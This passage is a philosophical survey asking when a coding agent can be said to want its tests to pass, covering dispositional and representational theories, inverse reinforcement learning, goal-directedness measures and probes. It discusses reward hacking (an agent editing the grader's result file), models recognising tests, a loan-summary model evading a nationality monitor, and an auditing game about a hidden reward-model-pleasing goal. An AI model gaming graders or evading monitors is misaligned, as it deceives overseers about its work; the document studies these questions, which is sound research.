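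One such argument might come from a richer theory of desire. According to Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Cappelen and Dever draw on Timothy Schroeder's list of features of desire. On this account, a system that has enough of the features has a desire. The system is typically disposed to do what it believes will bring the outcome about, to take pleasure when the outcome seems to have come about, to believe that the outcome is good, and to notice information that bears on it. D clearly covers the first feature and gives some support to the last. D leaves open whether M would take pleasure in a passing test, but M might not need to in order to have the desire.

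Friedman and Duede criticise researchers who look for an inner state with the features of a belief, desire or intention and conclude from those features alone that the model has the attitude. Probes can't easily distinguish believing something from accepting it for practical purposes, as a lawyer might accept a client's story while preparing a defence. To tell these apart, we have to vary the evidence and the practical stakes and see what changes.

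Friedman and Duede make a similar point about intentions. In an experiment they discuss, a model that was going to end a line of verse with "hat" also had an active representation of "cat", which influenced the words it wrote. Iwan Williams took such influences as a sign that the model's state lacked the commitment typical of an intention. But people often choose a plan partly because it leaves a second plan available, so Friedman and Duede think the same finding might be a sign of sensible planning. They would look at the model's behaviour in many other situations before deciding.

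Friedman and Duede's claim is about how we should identify attitudes, not about whether an inner state is an attitude because of the behaviour it produces. They explicitly allow that behaviour and belief may not match. If the engineers knew D, they would have all the behavioural evidence that Friedman and Duede could ask for, and it still wouldn't follow that M had G.

| View | Link between behaviour and having a goal | What follows if M has D |
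|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism, as Lederman and Mahowald describe it | A biconditional, with some wording that suggests identity or grounding | M has the goal |
| Goldstein and Levinstein | Stable dispositions are necessary, and interpretationists also think them sufficient | M has the goal if interpretationism is true; otherwise it may also need the right inner state |
| Chalmers | Identity by definition for quasi-desire, and no claim about desire | M has the quasi-desire |
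| Cappelen and Dever | Strong evidence that further argument could defeat | M very probably has the goal |
| Friedman and Duede | We need to study behaviour in order to identify attitudes | The behavioural evidence is complete, but the goal doesn't follow |

### What exactly has the goal

We have called M a language model that a program runs in a loop, but we have not said which thing would have the goal. It could be the trained network, whose weights may serve thousands of users at once. It could also be a single running conversation, or the character that the conversation presents, such as a helpful assistant with a name.

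According to Congdon, Chalmers considers four candidates for what people talk to when they use a chatbot, and rejects three of them:

- The model itself is a set of weights, which can't produce a reply until some hardware runs them.
- A particular piece of hardware isn't the answer either, because it handles many users' conversations together, and the company can move a conversation to other hardware without anyone noticing.
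- A "virtual instance" of the model, which many pieces of hardware run over time, would end if the company switched the conversation to another model, although the conversation could seemingly continue with the same partner.
- Chalmers prefers a thread, a series of brief runs of a model in which each run receives the conversation so far from the run before it.

*Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* reports Chalmers's comparison of a thread with an Amazon shopping cart, which also depends on many machines around the world. The post contrasts such virtual entities with Frodo, a fictional character who can't respond to what a reader says. This is a good reason to think that a thread exists and affects people, though it may seem too insubstantial to want anything. It isn't yet a reason to think that a thread has desires, since a shopping cart has none.

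Congdon objects that threads may be less unified than they look. Two different models could in principle take turns producing the words of a reply, and he expects that the reply would still make sense. He therefore suggests that what we talk to is the interaction of weights and context that produces a single token. But something that lasts for only one token could not find a bug, repair it and check the result, so it would be a poor candidate for having G.

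Goldstein and Levinstein also consider assigning goals to separate conversations. They suggest that if a user asks a model for poetry one day and a game of chess the next, we might say that there are two agents, and that only the second wants to win at chess. In a comment on a post by the blogger pauldfr, Goldstein worries that talk of role play comes from a misguided attempt to find one set of beliefs and desires for the whole model. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the alternative that the model has one stable goal throughout, such as pleasing the user, and that what it says doesn't always reflect what it believes.

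They also remark that questions about representation concern the language model first, whereas questions about dispositions to act concern the chatbot that developers build from it. They treat the two together because each chatbot works by sampling from a model. That is reasonable for a survey of the evidence, but the distinction matters when we ask which thing would have the goal. If the representation is in the network and the dispositions belong to the conversation, we can't attribute both to one agent without saying how the network and the conversation are related.

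Suppose the network and its program together have all the dispositions of having a goal, but only a running thread has the goal. Then having the dispositions isn't the same fact as having the goal, because the network and program have the dispositions and lack the goal. This is true even if they produce a thread with the goal every time they run. It also follows that having the dispositions isn't sufficient for that same thing to have the goal.

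The network's having D and the thread's having G are not necessarily equivalent. The program could be installed and ready while no conversation was running, and it would still be disposed to repair code, just as a glass is fragile when nothing is striking it. At that time there would be no thread to have G. This matters if someone replies that the two are one fact, described first as a fact about the network and then as a fact about the thread, much as we can describe one fact by saying that Ann is taller than Ben or that Ben is shorter than Ann. An intensionalist would accept that reply if the two were necessarily equivalent, but has to reject it because they are not. A hyperintensionalist who thinks that a fact partly consists of the thing it is about may also reject it, since the network and the thread are different things.

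A better response is to give the thread its own dispositions. A thread's having G might be the same fact as the system that runs it being disposed to continue it in ways that would lead to passing tests. The goal and the dispositions would then both belong to the thread. This also changes what the engineers need to know, since a thread that has already received fifty messages can't be in a situation where it received different ones, so its dispositions cover only the ways that conversation could continue.

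Suppose the operator asks M to write in the voice of a bored programmer who doesn't care about tests. M's messages might complain about the work while its commands continued to repair the code. The character wouldn't want the tests to pass, but the thread would still have the dispositions of something that does. *Language Models as Agent Models* argues that the network's internal states represent the beliefs and desires of whoever might have written the text. The network may not share those desires, just as a novelist can represent a captain's wish to kill a whale without sharing it. So if researchers found a representation of a desire in M's network, they would still have to show that it guided M's commands and didn't merely help M to write in character.

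### What each link lets the engineers infer

Suppose that the engineers have settled which thing they mean by M. They can then argue as follows:

1. M has D.
2. If M has D, then M has G.
3. Therefore, M has G.

The second premise follows if D and G are identical, if they are necessarily equivalent, or if no possible system has D without G. The last claim is the weakest, and an engineer who has established it does not need to establish identity to make this inference.

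In fact, relying on identity makes the inference less secure. Identity entails necessary equivalence, which entails that D is sufficient for G, so nobody should be more confident of an earlier claim in this series than of a later one. Where P is an engineer's degree of confidence and she is certain that M has D:

P(identity) ≤ P(necessary equivalence) ≤ P(D is sufficient for G) ≤ P(M has G)

Suppose, for illustration, that she gives these first three claims probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Suppose she also thinks that D is fairly good evidence even if it isn't sufficient, and that M would then have G with probability 0.6. Her confidence that M has G should be 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.8. She could therefore be fairly sure that M has G while doubting that having G is the same fact as having D.

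The evidential part of this calculation depends on whether a link we know from humans and animals also holds for M. Before people built calculating machines, anything that could reliably multiply two large numbers could also count sheep. That link was very reliable, but it held because everything that did arithmetic was a person, so it was no guide to whether a calculator could count sheep.

Cappelen and Dever consider the worry that we may detect minds only by recognising people, who have them. If so, our success so far wouldn't show that we can judge things that have minds without being people, or that resemble people without having minds. They answer that we don't seem to rely on outward resemblance to people, since we readily ascribe mental states to fictional creatures with very different bodies. These cases show that we are willing to apply the same methods to unfamiliar creatures,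 but not that the methods would give the right answers, because an author decides what a fictional creature thinks.

Language models also call for particular caution because developers train them on text by people who had goals, so a model could produce some of the signs of a goal by reproducing patterns in that text. It is less plausible that this explains all of D, which includes repairing programs unlike any in the training data. But the possibility means that the engineers can't just treat M as another animal. They need some idea of why behaviour like Ines's goes with having a goal, so that they can check whether the same reason applies to M.

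### What would change if there were one fact

Identity doesn't strengthen the inference from D to G, but it does affect what else the engineers can sensibly ask. If G is D, then once they know that M has D, they have nothing more to discover about whether M has the goal. They could still study how M's weights produce its dispositions.

Goldstein and Levinstein think complete access to a model's internal activity will eventually make the question easier for representationalists, but Friedman and Duede report that Cappelen and Dever consider research on internal activity neither necessary nor sufficient for finding mental states. Cappelen and Dever imagine a "Chomsky module" that constrains what the brain does but lies outside its ordinary neural circuits. Researchers who measured only the firing of neurons would miss it, however important it was. The example gives a fair reason to be wary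 of incomplete methods, but it doesn't support identifying G with D, because the module would itself be inside the system.

Identity also limits how a goal can explain behaviour. If having the goal is the same fact as having the dispositions, the goal can't produce them, since nothing produces itself. An engineer who asks why the model has this whole pattern of dispositions would then need an answer about its training, weights or instructions, though she could still explain a single edit by saying that the model wants the tests to pass. If the two facts are distinct, the goal might explain the whole pattern, even if neither fact could hold without the other.

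Suppose next that the developers retrain M so that it never tries to make the tests pass, whatever the circumstances. If having the goal is the same fact as having the old pattern of dispositions, or necessarily equivalent to it, the retraining has removed the goal. But if the old pattern was only sufficient for the goal, M might still have the goal, like the monk who wants to see the sea but never goes. The developers would then have to rule out a goal that no longer affects what M does.

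D is too demanding a test of whether M still has the goal, since M would lose D if it began to overlook one rare kind of bug. Anyone who infers from a change in behaviour that a system has lost its goal needs to say how much of the pattern the system can lose and still have the goal.

### Moral status

Some of these authors care whether language models have desires partly because the answer might affect how we should treat them. Goldstein and Levinstein cite the theory that we can harm someone by frustrating her desires, but add that a system may need more than desires, including consciousness, before it can be harmed. In their paper on AI wellbeing, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that many accounts of belief and desire allow language agents to have both, and they question whether such accounts should include dispositions to have conscious experiences. They recognise that psychofunctionalists,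 who define mental states by the roles that empirical psychology finds in humans, may disagree because these agents work so differently from humans internally.

Lederman and Mahowald say that an interpretationist can ascribe beliefs and desires to a language model without thinking it conscious or sentient, and they doubt that current models are either. Cappelen and Dever think that their own conclusion has massive moral and political implications, but they leave these for later work and decline to discuss consciousness. Friedman and Duede hope that careful study of behaviour will help answer questions such as what, if anything, we owe to language models.

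These differences matter more for M's moral status than whether G and D are the same fact. If frustrating a desire is enough to harm something, and D is sufficient for a desire, the engineers might harm M by stopping it before the tests pass. If harm also requires consciousness, D may leave open whether stopping M harms it, even if D settles what M wants. A quasi-desire is a much weaker basis for concern, since a Roomba has one and few people think they wrong it by switching it off.

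It also matters whether the desire belongs to the network or to each thread. Congdon says Chalmers asks what we would owe to beings that a company could create and destroy by the million in fractions of a second. If the network has the goal, stopping one conversation might set it back no more than closing one office sets back a large firm. If each thread has its own goal, stopping the conversation might end the only project that subject ever had.

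## Inferring a model's goal from observed behaviour

Nobody knows a real model's complete profile of dispositions, because engineers have records of only finitely many runs. To reach a conclusion about the model's goal, they have to infer the profile from those records and then infer the goal from the profile. If having the goal is the same fact as having the profile, the second inference is unnecessary, but the first is as hard as before.

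Suppose the engineers don't yet know whether M has D. They have watched it work on 1,000 projects. At the end of each project, a program called the grader ran the tests and wrote the result to a file. The tests passed and the file recorded a pass every time. We would expect this if M's goal is for the tests to pass, but also if its goal is for the grader to record a pass, because M could get that result only by repairing the code.

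The two goals would lead to different behaviour in other circumstances. If M could edit the file and the bug was hard to fix, an agent that wanted only the recorded pass would edit the file, whereas an agent that wanted the tests to pass would keep repairing the code. These agents have different profiles, so someone who identifies goals with profiles is no better able than anyone else to tell which one M is. Investigators already face such questions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged in August 2026 that the agents behind an attack on the company Hugging Face seemed to be motivated mainly by a wish to understand how an evaluation's scorer worked.

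### From a record to a profile

If the 1,000 projects were a random sample of the circumstances M will meet, the engineers could estimate an upper limit on how often M edits the file. If M edits it in a proportion p of circumstances, the chance of seeing no edits in 1,000 independent runs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.003. The engineers could therefore be fairly confident that M edits the file in fewer than three circumstances in a thousand, though that could still mean nearly 3,000 edits in a million runs.

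Test projects are rarely a random sample, however, and a model may be able to tell that it is in a test. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* reports an experiment in which researchers asked several Google models whether they would be likely to see prompts from MASK, a set of scenarios for measuring honesty, in ordinary use. All but one of the models found most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher or a machine learning engineer had written them. The researchers admit that the question itself may have made the models suspicious. But if M behaves differently when it recognises a test, running more recognisable tests will not show how it behaves otherwise.

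### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

Even perfect data from one environment may not determine what an agent would do in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove this under assumptions that favour the observer. The observer knows what quantity the agent maximises and has unlimited data. The agent always takes the decision it expects to do best, and it correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the observer watches it. But the observer doesn't know what the agent believes about cause and effect.

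One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to maximise the average of an outcome scored 0 or 1. A patient's blood pressure also affects the outcome, and 40% of the original patients have good blood pressure. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that gives them all good blood pressure. The AI might have either of two causal models, which make the same predictions for the original data but different ones for the new patients.

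| Average outcome that the AI expects | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, on either picture | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| New patients, on the first picture | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| New patients, on the second picture | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The pictures differ on how patients with poor blood pressure would have responded to each treatment if their blood pressure had been good. The original data contain nothing about this, so an observer cannot tell which treatment the AI would choose for the new patients.

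Bellot and colleagues also prove exactly when an observer can rule a decision out. In a simple case like this one, the observer can rule out treatment 0 only if the following holds in the original data:

P(good blood pressure and outcome 1, given treatment 1) + P(good blood pressure and outcome 0, given treatment 0) > 1

Neither probability can exceed 0.4, the proportion of patients with good blood pressure, so the sum cannot exceed 0.8. The same limit applies to ruling out treatment 1, so the observer could not have ruled out either treatment, whatever their effects. An observer can learn much about a new circumstance from the record only if that circumstance was common in the old environment.

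In this example, engineers who are certain that the AI, M, wants the tests to pass may still be unable to predict what it would do with an unfamiliar grader, because that also depends on what M believes makes tests pass. Bellot and colleagues' result doesn't favour any theory of belief, since they use causal models to represent an agent's decisions without claiming that anything inside the agent resembles those models.

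### One policy and many rewards

Now suppose the engineers have completed the first step and know M's whole profile. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding them, usually describe a goal as a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each state. They describe behaviour as a policy, which specifies what the agent does in each state. Inferring the reward function from the policy is called inverse reinforcement learning.

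Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that a policy depends both on a reward function and on how the agent turns rewards into actions, which they call its planner. Here are three agents that always choose action a over action b:

| Planner | Reward for a | Reward for b | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | a |
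| Take the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | a |
| Take a, whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | a |

Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because for any policy, a planner could ignore rewards and follow that policy.

It is tempting to reply that we should choose the simplest combination. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and they argue that this doesn't help:

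1. Any combination that fits a policy lets us work the policy out, so describing the combination can't take much less code than describing the policy.
2. Once we have the policy, we can give a reward of 1 to whatever action it selects and 0 to every other action, and add the planner that takes the highest reward. This takes very little extra code.
3. This artificial combination is therefore about as simple as any combination that fits.
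4. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes very little code, so simplicity does not even distinguish a reward function from its negative.

The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which a favoured answer was a single symbol.

The reversed rewards threaten the second step less than they seem to. If an agent always acts to lower a number, that number works as a penalty, even if we call it a reward. The first two rows of the table therefore describe the same goal with opposite signs. A dispositionalist would say that the agent wants to take action a, and so should a representationalist who defines desires by their causal role.

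Imperfect agents pose a more serious problem. Suppose M gives up after twenty failed repairs. Its goal may be to make the tests pass, but it may be bad at judging when to persist. Or its goal may be to make them pass only if it can do so without too many attempts. Armstrong and Mindermann are mainly concerned with people, whose choices reflect biases as well as values. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. To separate values from biases, we need assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and observation alone can't supply them.

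If having a goal is just having certain behavioural dispositions, then when a persistent error and a limited goal would lead to exactly the same behaviour, there is no fact about which of them M has. That conclusion is acceptable for M but harder to accept for people. If one person eats cake every night because she prefers it to being healthy, and another does so from weakness of will, they seem to want different things even if they would act alike in every circumstance.

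Different reward functions can also lead a perfect planner to behave in the same way. Let s be the current state, s′ the next state, and γ a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent discounts rewards for each step it has to wait. For any bounded function Φ of states, we can define a new reward:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′ doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. Here γ is the discount factor and Φ is a function that assigns a number to each state. In the discounted sum of rewards, each γΦ(s′) cancels the −Φ(s) of the next step. Of the added terms, only −Φ of the starting state remains, and the agent can't affect it.

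For example, suppose R gives M a reward of 1 when the last failing test passes and 0 otherwise. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be the negative of the number of failing tests. M starts with two failing tests and fixes one at each step.

| Step | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| From two failing tests to one | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1 |
| From one failing test to none | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 1 = 2 |
| Discounted total | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 1.1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.9 |

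If M wasted a step before starting, the totals would be 0.81 and 2.81. The total under R′ is higher by 2 whether or not M wastes the step, so M has the same reason not to waste time under both reward functions.

R rewards only finishing, while R′ also rewards each repair. If goals are profiles, a perfect planner still has the same goal under either reward. A representationalist may say that the goals differ, because one system might represent every repair as worth having for its own sake and the other only as a means. But the two rewards are equivalent only for perfect planners. For an agent that looked one step ahead, repairing the first test and wasting the step would be equally good under R, but under R′ the repair would earn 1.1 and wasting the step 0.2. Real systems with these rewards might therefore have different profiles, in which case identifying goals with profiles gives no reason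 to count their goals as the same.

### Choosing the tests

Engineers can learn more about an agent's goal if they choose the circumstances in which they watch it. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that always takes the shortest route to square x in a maze. It may value only x, or it may also value square y a little. To find out, the experimenter moves the walls. If the agent heads for y when x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four, it values y too.

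The engineers could do something similar with M by designing projects in which an honest repair takes eleven edits and changing the grader's file takes four. They may learn more about M's goal from one well-chosen project of this kind than from another thousand ordinary ones.

Amin and Singh then ask what an experimenter could discover who was able to make any action lead anywhere. They assume that the agent plans perfectly and that its reward depends only on the state it is in. Their method has two stages:

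- The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and the same procedure finds the worst.
- In every other state, the agent can either stay or take a gamble between the best and worst states. By adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent, the experimenter finds where that state's reward lies between the two extremes.

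With 1,000 states, ten rounds are enough to find the best state and ten more to find the worst. Another seven rounds determine the reward of every other state to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. By contrast, when Amin and Singh simulated an agent in a ten-by-ten grid with rewards of up to 10, even the best analysis of a single maze misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5.

No experiment can detect whether a constant has been added to every reward, or whether every reward has been multiplied by the same positive number. Amin and Singh say that such reward functions are not "really" different, and compare them to the same sum in dollars and in cents. That seems right for these cases on any theory of goals. But their reason is that agents with these reward functions would behave identically in every environment, and a representationalist wouldn't accept that identical behaviour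 always means identical goals.

The experimenter also can't rule out an agent that is indifferent to everything, because such an agent could do anything, including exactly what an agent with a goal would do. Amin and Singh set this possibility aside, but if a system could be indifferent and still have the complete profile of an agent that wants the tests to pass, its profile would not guarantee that it wanted anything.

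### Measuring goal-directedness

Instead of asking which goal a system has, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how far its behaviour looks like the pursuit of a given goal. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, builds on Dennett's intentional stance and compares predictions based on the goal with random guesses:

1. Represent the goal by a utility function U, which gives a number to each outcome.
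2. For each average utility that an agent could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. These policies model agents that pursue U with different degrees of competence, and assume as little else about them as possible.
3. Find the policy in this set that best predicts the system's actual choices, and subtract the score for random guessing.

In symbols, where π is the system's policy, π* ranges over the policies from the second step, and n is the number of options at each decision:

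MEG = max over π* of the average, under π, of Σ [log π*(choice, given what the system observes) − log(1/n)]

For example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives this move an 80% chance. With natural logarithms, the mouse scores 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5, which is about 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two options.

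A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident. They mention the option of making the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance.

We cannot tell from the score which of the two possible goals M has. In the 1,000 projects, every course of action that made the tests pass also made the grader record a pass, so the two utility functions give the same numbers and M gets the same score for each goal. The lookup table T would get the same scores as M, so anyone who doubts that T has a goal should treat a high score as evidence of a goal, not as a measurement of one.

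### Whether the measurements are objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, a goal-directedness score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not how much of some property the system has.

Part of their case rests on examples where nothing the agent does makes a difference. If a mouse will fall into a black hole whichever way it moves, then moving at random gets it there as well as any other policy. But every mouse in this situation gets a MEG score of 0, because the most random policy is then the same as the random guess. This seems right, since we can't learn from the mouse's movements whether it wants to reach the black hole.

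A better objection is the case of a mouse that searches a grid with no cheese. It also scores 0, because it can't affect whether it gets cheese, yet its search might be thorough and obviously purposeful. The same would be true of M if it worked methodically on tests that no program could pass. To recognise these goals, we have to compare the agent's behaviour with what would work if its beliefs were true.

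Another difficulty is how finely to describe a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry, and whether wanting cheese tomorrow counts. Many of these goals would lead to different behaviour in some circumstance, so further tests could separate them. If two descriptions imply the same behaviour in every circumstance, someone who identifies goals with behavioural dispositions can say they describe the same goal. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* takes a similar view of belief. Its example is a man who says he left his keycard at home but may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket.

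Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that if Dennett is right, several interpretations of a system can be equally good in different contexts. This is a good reason not to treat any single score as *the* degree to which M is goal-directed, but some facts about goals can still be objective. A mountain's height depends on which sea level we choose as the baseline, but once we have chosen, anyone can measure it. Similarly, whether M's behaviour fits one goal better than another, in projects where the two would lead to different behaviour, does not depend on the observer. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions, though they would prefer to study how agents behave in realistic simulations.

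Rajcic and Søgaard are equally sceptical about finding goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard admit that the classifiers might be to blame, but they think the deeper reason is that networks can realise the same goal in too many ways. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because the two groups of networks computed different functions, so the information must have been in the weights even if the classifiers couldn't extract it. Other researchers usually look for information in a network's activity while it runs, and have had more success.

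### Combining behavioural tests with probes

The most detailed recent study of this kind is by Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They combined behavioural tests with probes of internal activity because they doubt that language models satisfy the assumptions, such as perfect planning, of the earlier work on choosing environments.

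In one study, researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. They used five grid sizes, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, and six densities of walls. For each combination they generated ten grids and ran the model ten times on each, for a total of 3,000 runs. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to accidental features of the layout.

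When the model needed a key to open a door in the grid, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. We could describe this as a second, weaker goal or as a bias in pursuing the first, and Armstrong and Mindermann say we can't choose between such descriptions by observation.

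To find out whether the model's mistakes came from false beliefs, the researchers trained probes to reconstruct the map from the network's activity. The better type of probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average, even on the largest grids. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real map were optimal on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures reflect an inaccurate picture of the grid, not a lack of goal-directedness.

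This is the right kind of comparison because it tests behaviour against the agent's own information, but the results are open to doubt. Averaged over the grid sizes, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map and about 87% on the real one, so the real map fitted its behaviour better than its supposed beliefs did. Arghal and colleagues think this is because they picked a single position each for the model and the goal from a blurred map. Some mistaken moves would also match an inaccurate map by chance.

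The researchers could also predict the model's next move from its internal activity, with 41.5% accuracy before it had reasoned about the move and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. The evidence that these internal states cause its behaviour is much weaker. The model's choices changed only when the researchers replaced some of the activity in every layer at once with activity from a run with a different layout. Replacing activity in a single layer, at the points in the text where the probes had read the map, had no effect.

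As with Othello-GPT, the map the probes found is more like a belief than a goal, because an agent that wanted to avoid the goal square would find it just as useful. The model's moves, not the map, show that it was trying to reach that square.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in 2025 to test whether investigators could discover a language model's hidden goal. They trained the model to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about this training. The three teams with access to its weights and training data discovered the goal. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed to discover the goal.

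The result suggests that conversation alone can be a poor way to find a model's goal, but it doesn't show that the successful teams succeeded because they could look inside the model. There were only four teams, and the successful ones also had the training data, which contained clues about the objective. The designers themselves relied on behaviour to check that the model had the objective they intended. The model exploited weaknesses in reward models that they had told it about but had never rewarded it for exploiting.

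### The difficulty of labelling examples

To test a method for detecting goals, researchers need examples in which they already know the goal. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that nobody yet has suitable examples of strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. Whether a false statement counts as strategic deception depends on what the model believes and wants.

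Developers trained a model to summarise loan applications and rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It might have planned to mislead the monitor, or it might have acquired a habit of writing critically about those applicants without aiming to mislead anyone.

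Further observation can help distinguish a plan from a habit by revealing more of an animal's behavioural dispositions. A dog that whines at the door to be let out to play may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when the owner is obviously sceptical, habit is the better explanation.

With language models, an experiment that changes the circumstances may also change the model's beliefs. When researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Gemini may have come to believe this, in which case it wasn't lying. By contrast, when Gemini was playing characters from MASK, it almost always returned to its own identity once they told it to stop role-playing. In another test, a user told the model Gemma that a correct answer would help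 to build a biological weapon. Gemma often gave a wrong answer and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to do.

Animals are easier to interpret than language models, because we can usually assume that they want food, safety or a mate, and work out their beliefs from what they do. With a language model, we may know neither its beliefs nor its goals. Training a model to have a particular belief doesn't avoid the problem, since researchers still have to use the same uncertain methods to check whether the training worked.

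### What inner evidence is evidence of

Suppose the engineers look inside M and find a state that tracks the grader's file and influences every command M gives. Someone who identifies goals with profiles would treat this as evidence about dispositions the engineers haven't observed. It suggests that M would edit the file if it could. If the engineers later learned M's complete profile and found that M would never edit the file, the state would no longer give them any reason to think M wanted the recorded pass. For a representationalist, the state may be the goal itself, so M might want the recorded pass but never edit the file because it is convinced the grader would notice.

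If the engineers found no inner state that corresponded to a goal, only a representationalist would have to conclude that M had no goal. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives an example of how a pattern of behaviour could arise without such a state. A chess program might often make a certain kind of attack because its search through possible moves keeps leading to it, even though no part of the program represents that kind of attack.

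On either view, researchers usually need behaviour to interpret what they find inside a system. Friedman and Duede mention a classifier that seemed to detect whether a model represented a statement as true. Its makers trained it on affirmative statements, and it failed when others tried it on negative ones, so it had been detecting something else. Friedman and Duede also describe research on electric fish, which sense objects through an electric field. Scientists knew which signals to study only after watching the fish catch prey, and this led them to a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

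A simple calculation shows where the choice of theory matters. Suppose the engineers think it 80% likely that M wants the tests to pass and 20% likely that it wants the grader to record a pass. The 1,000 projects leave these figures unchanged, since both goals predicted the same results. Now they apply a probe that gives a positive result for 60% of models that want the recorded pass and 10% of models that want the tests to pass. If the result for M is positive, the probability that it wants the recorded pass rises to

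(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6

The probe therefore reverses the engineers' opinion, which no run has done. But someone must first have found the figures of 60% and 10% by trying the probe on models whose goals were already known. If goals are profiles, researchers can in principle identify such models by giving them many chances to edit the file and observing what they do. Their labels for these models will be uncertain only because they have observed them in too few circumstances. If a goal is an inner state that behaviour doesn't guarantee, more observation can't remove all the uncertainty, and researchers will also need a theory of which inner states are goals before they can say how accurate the probe is.
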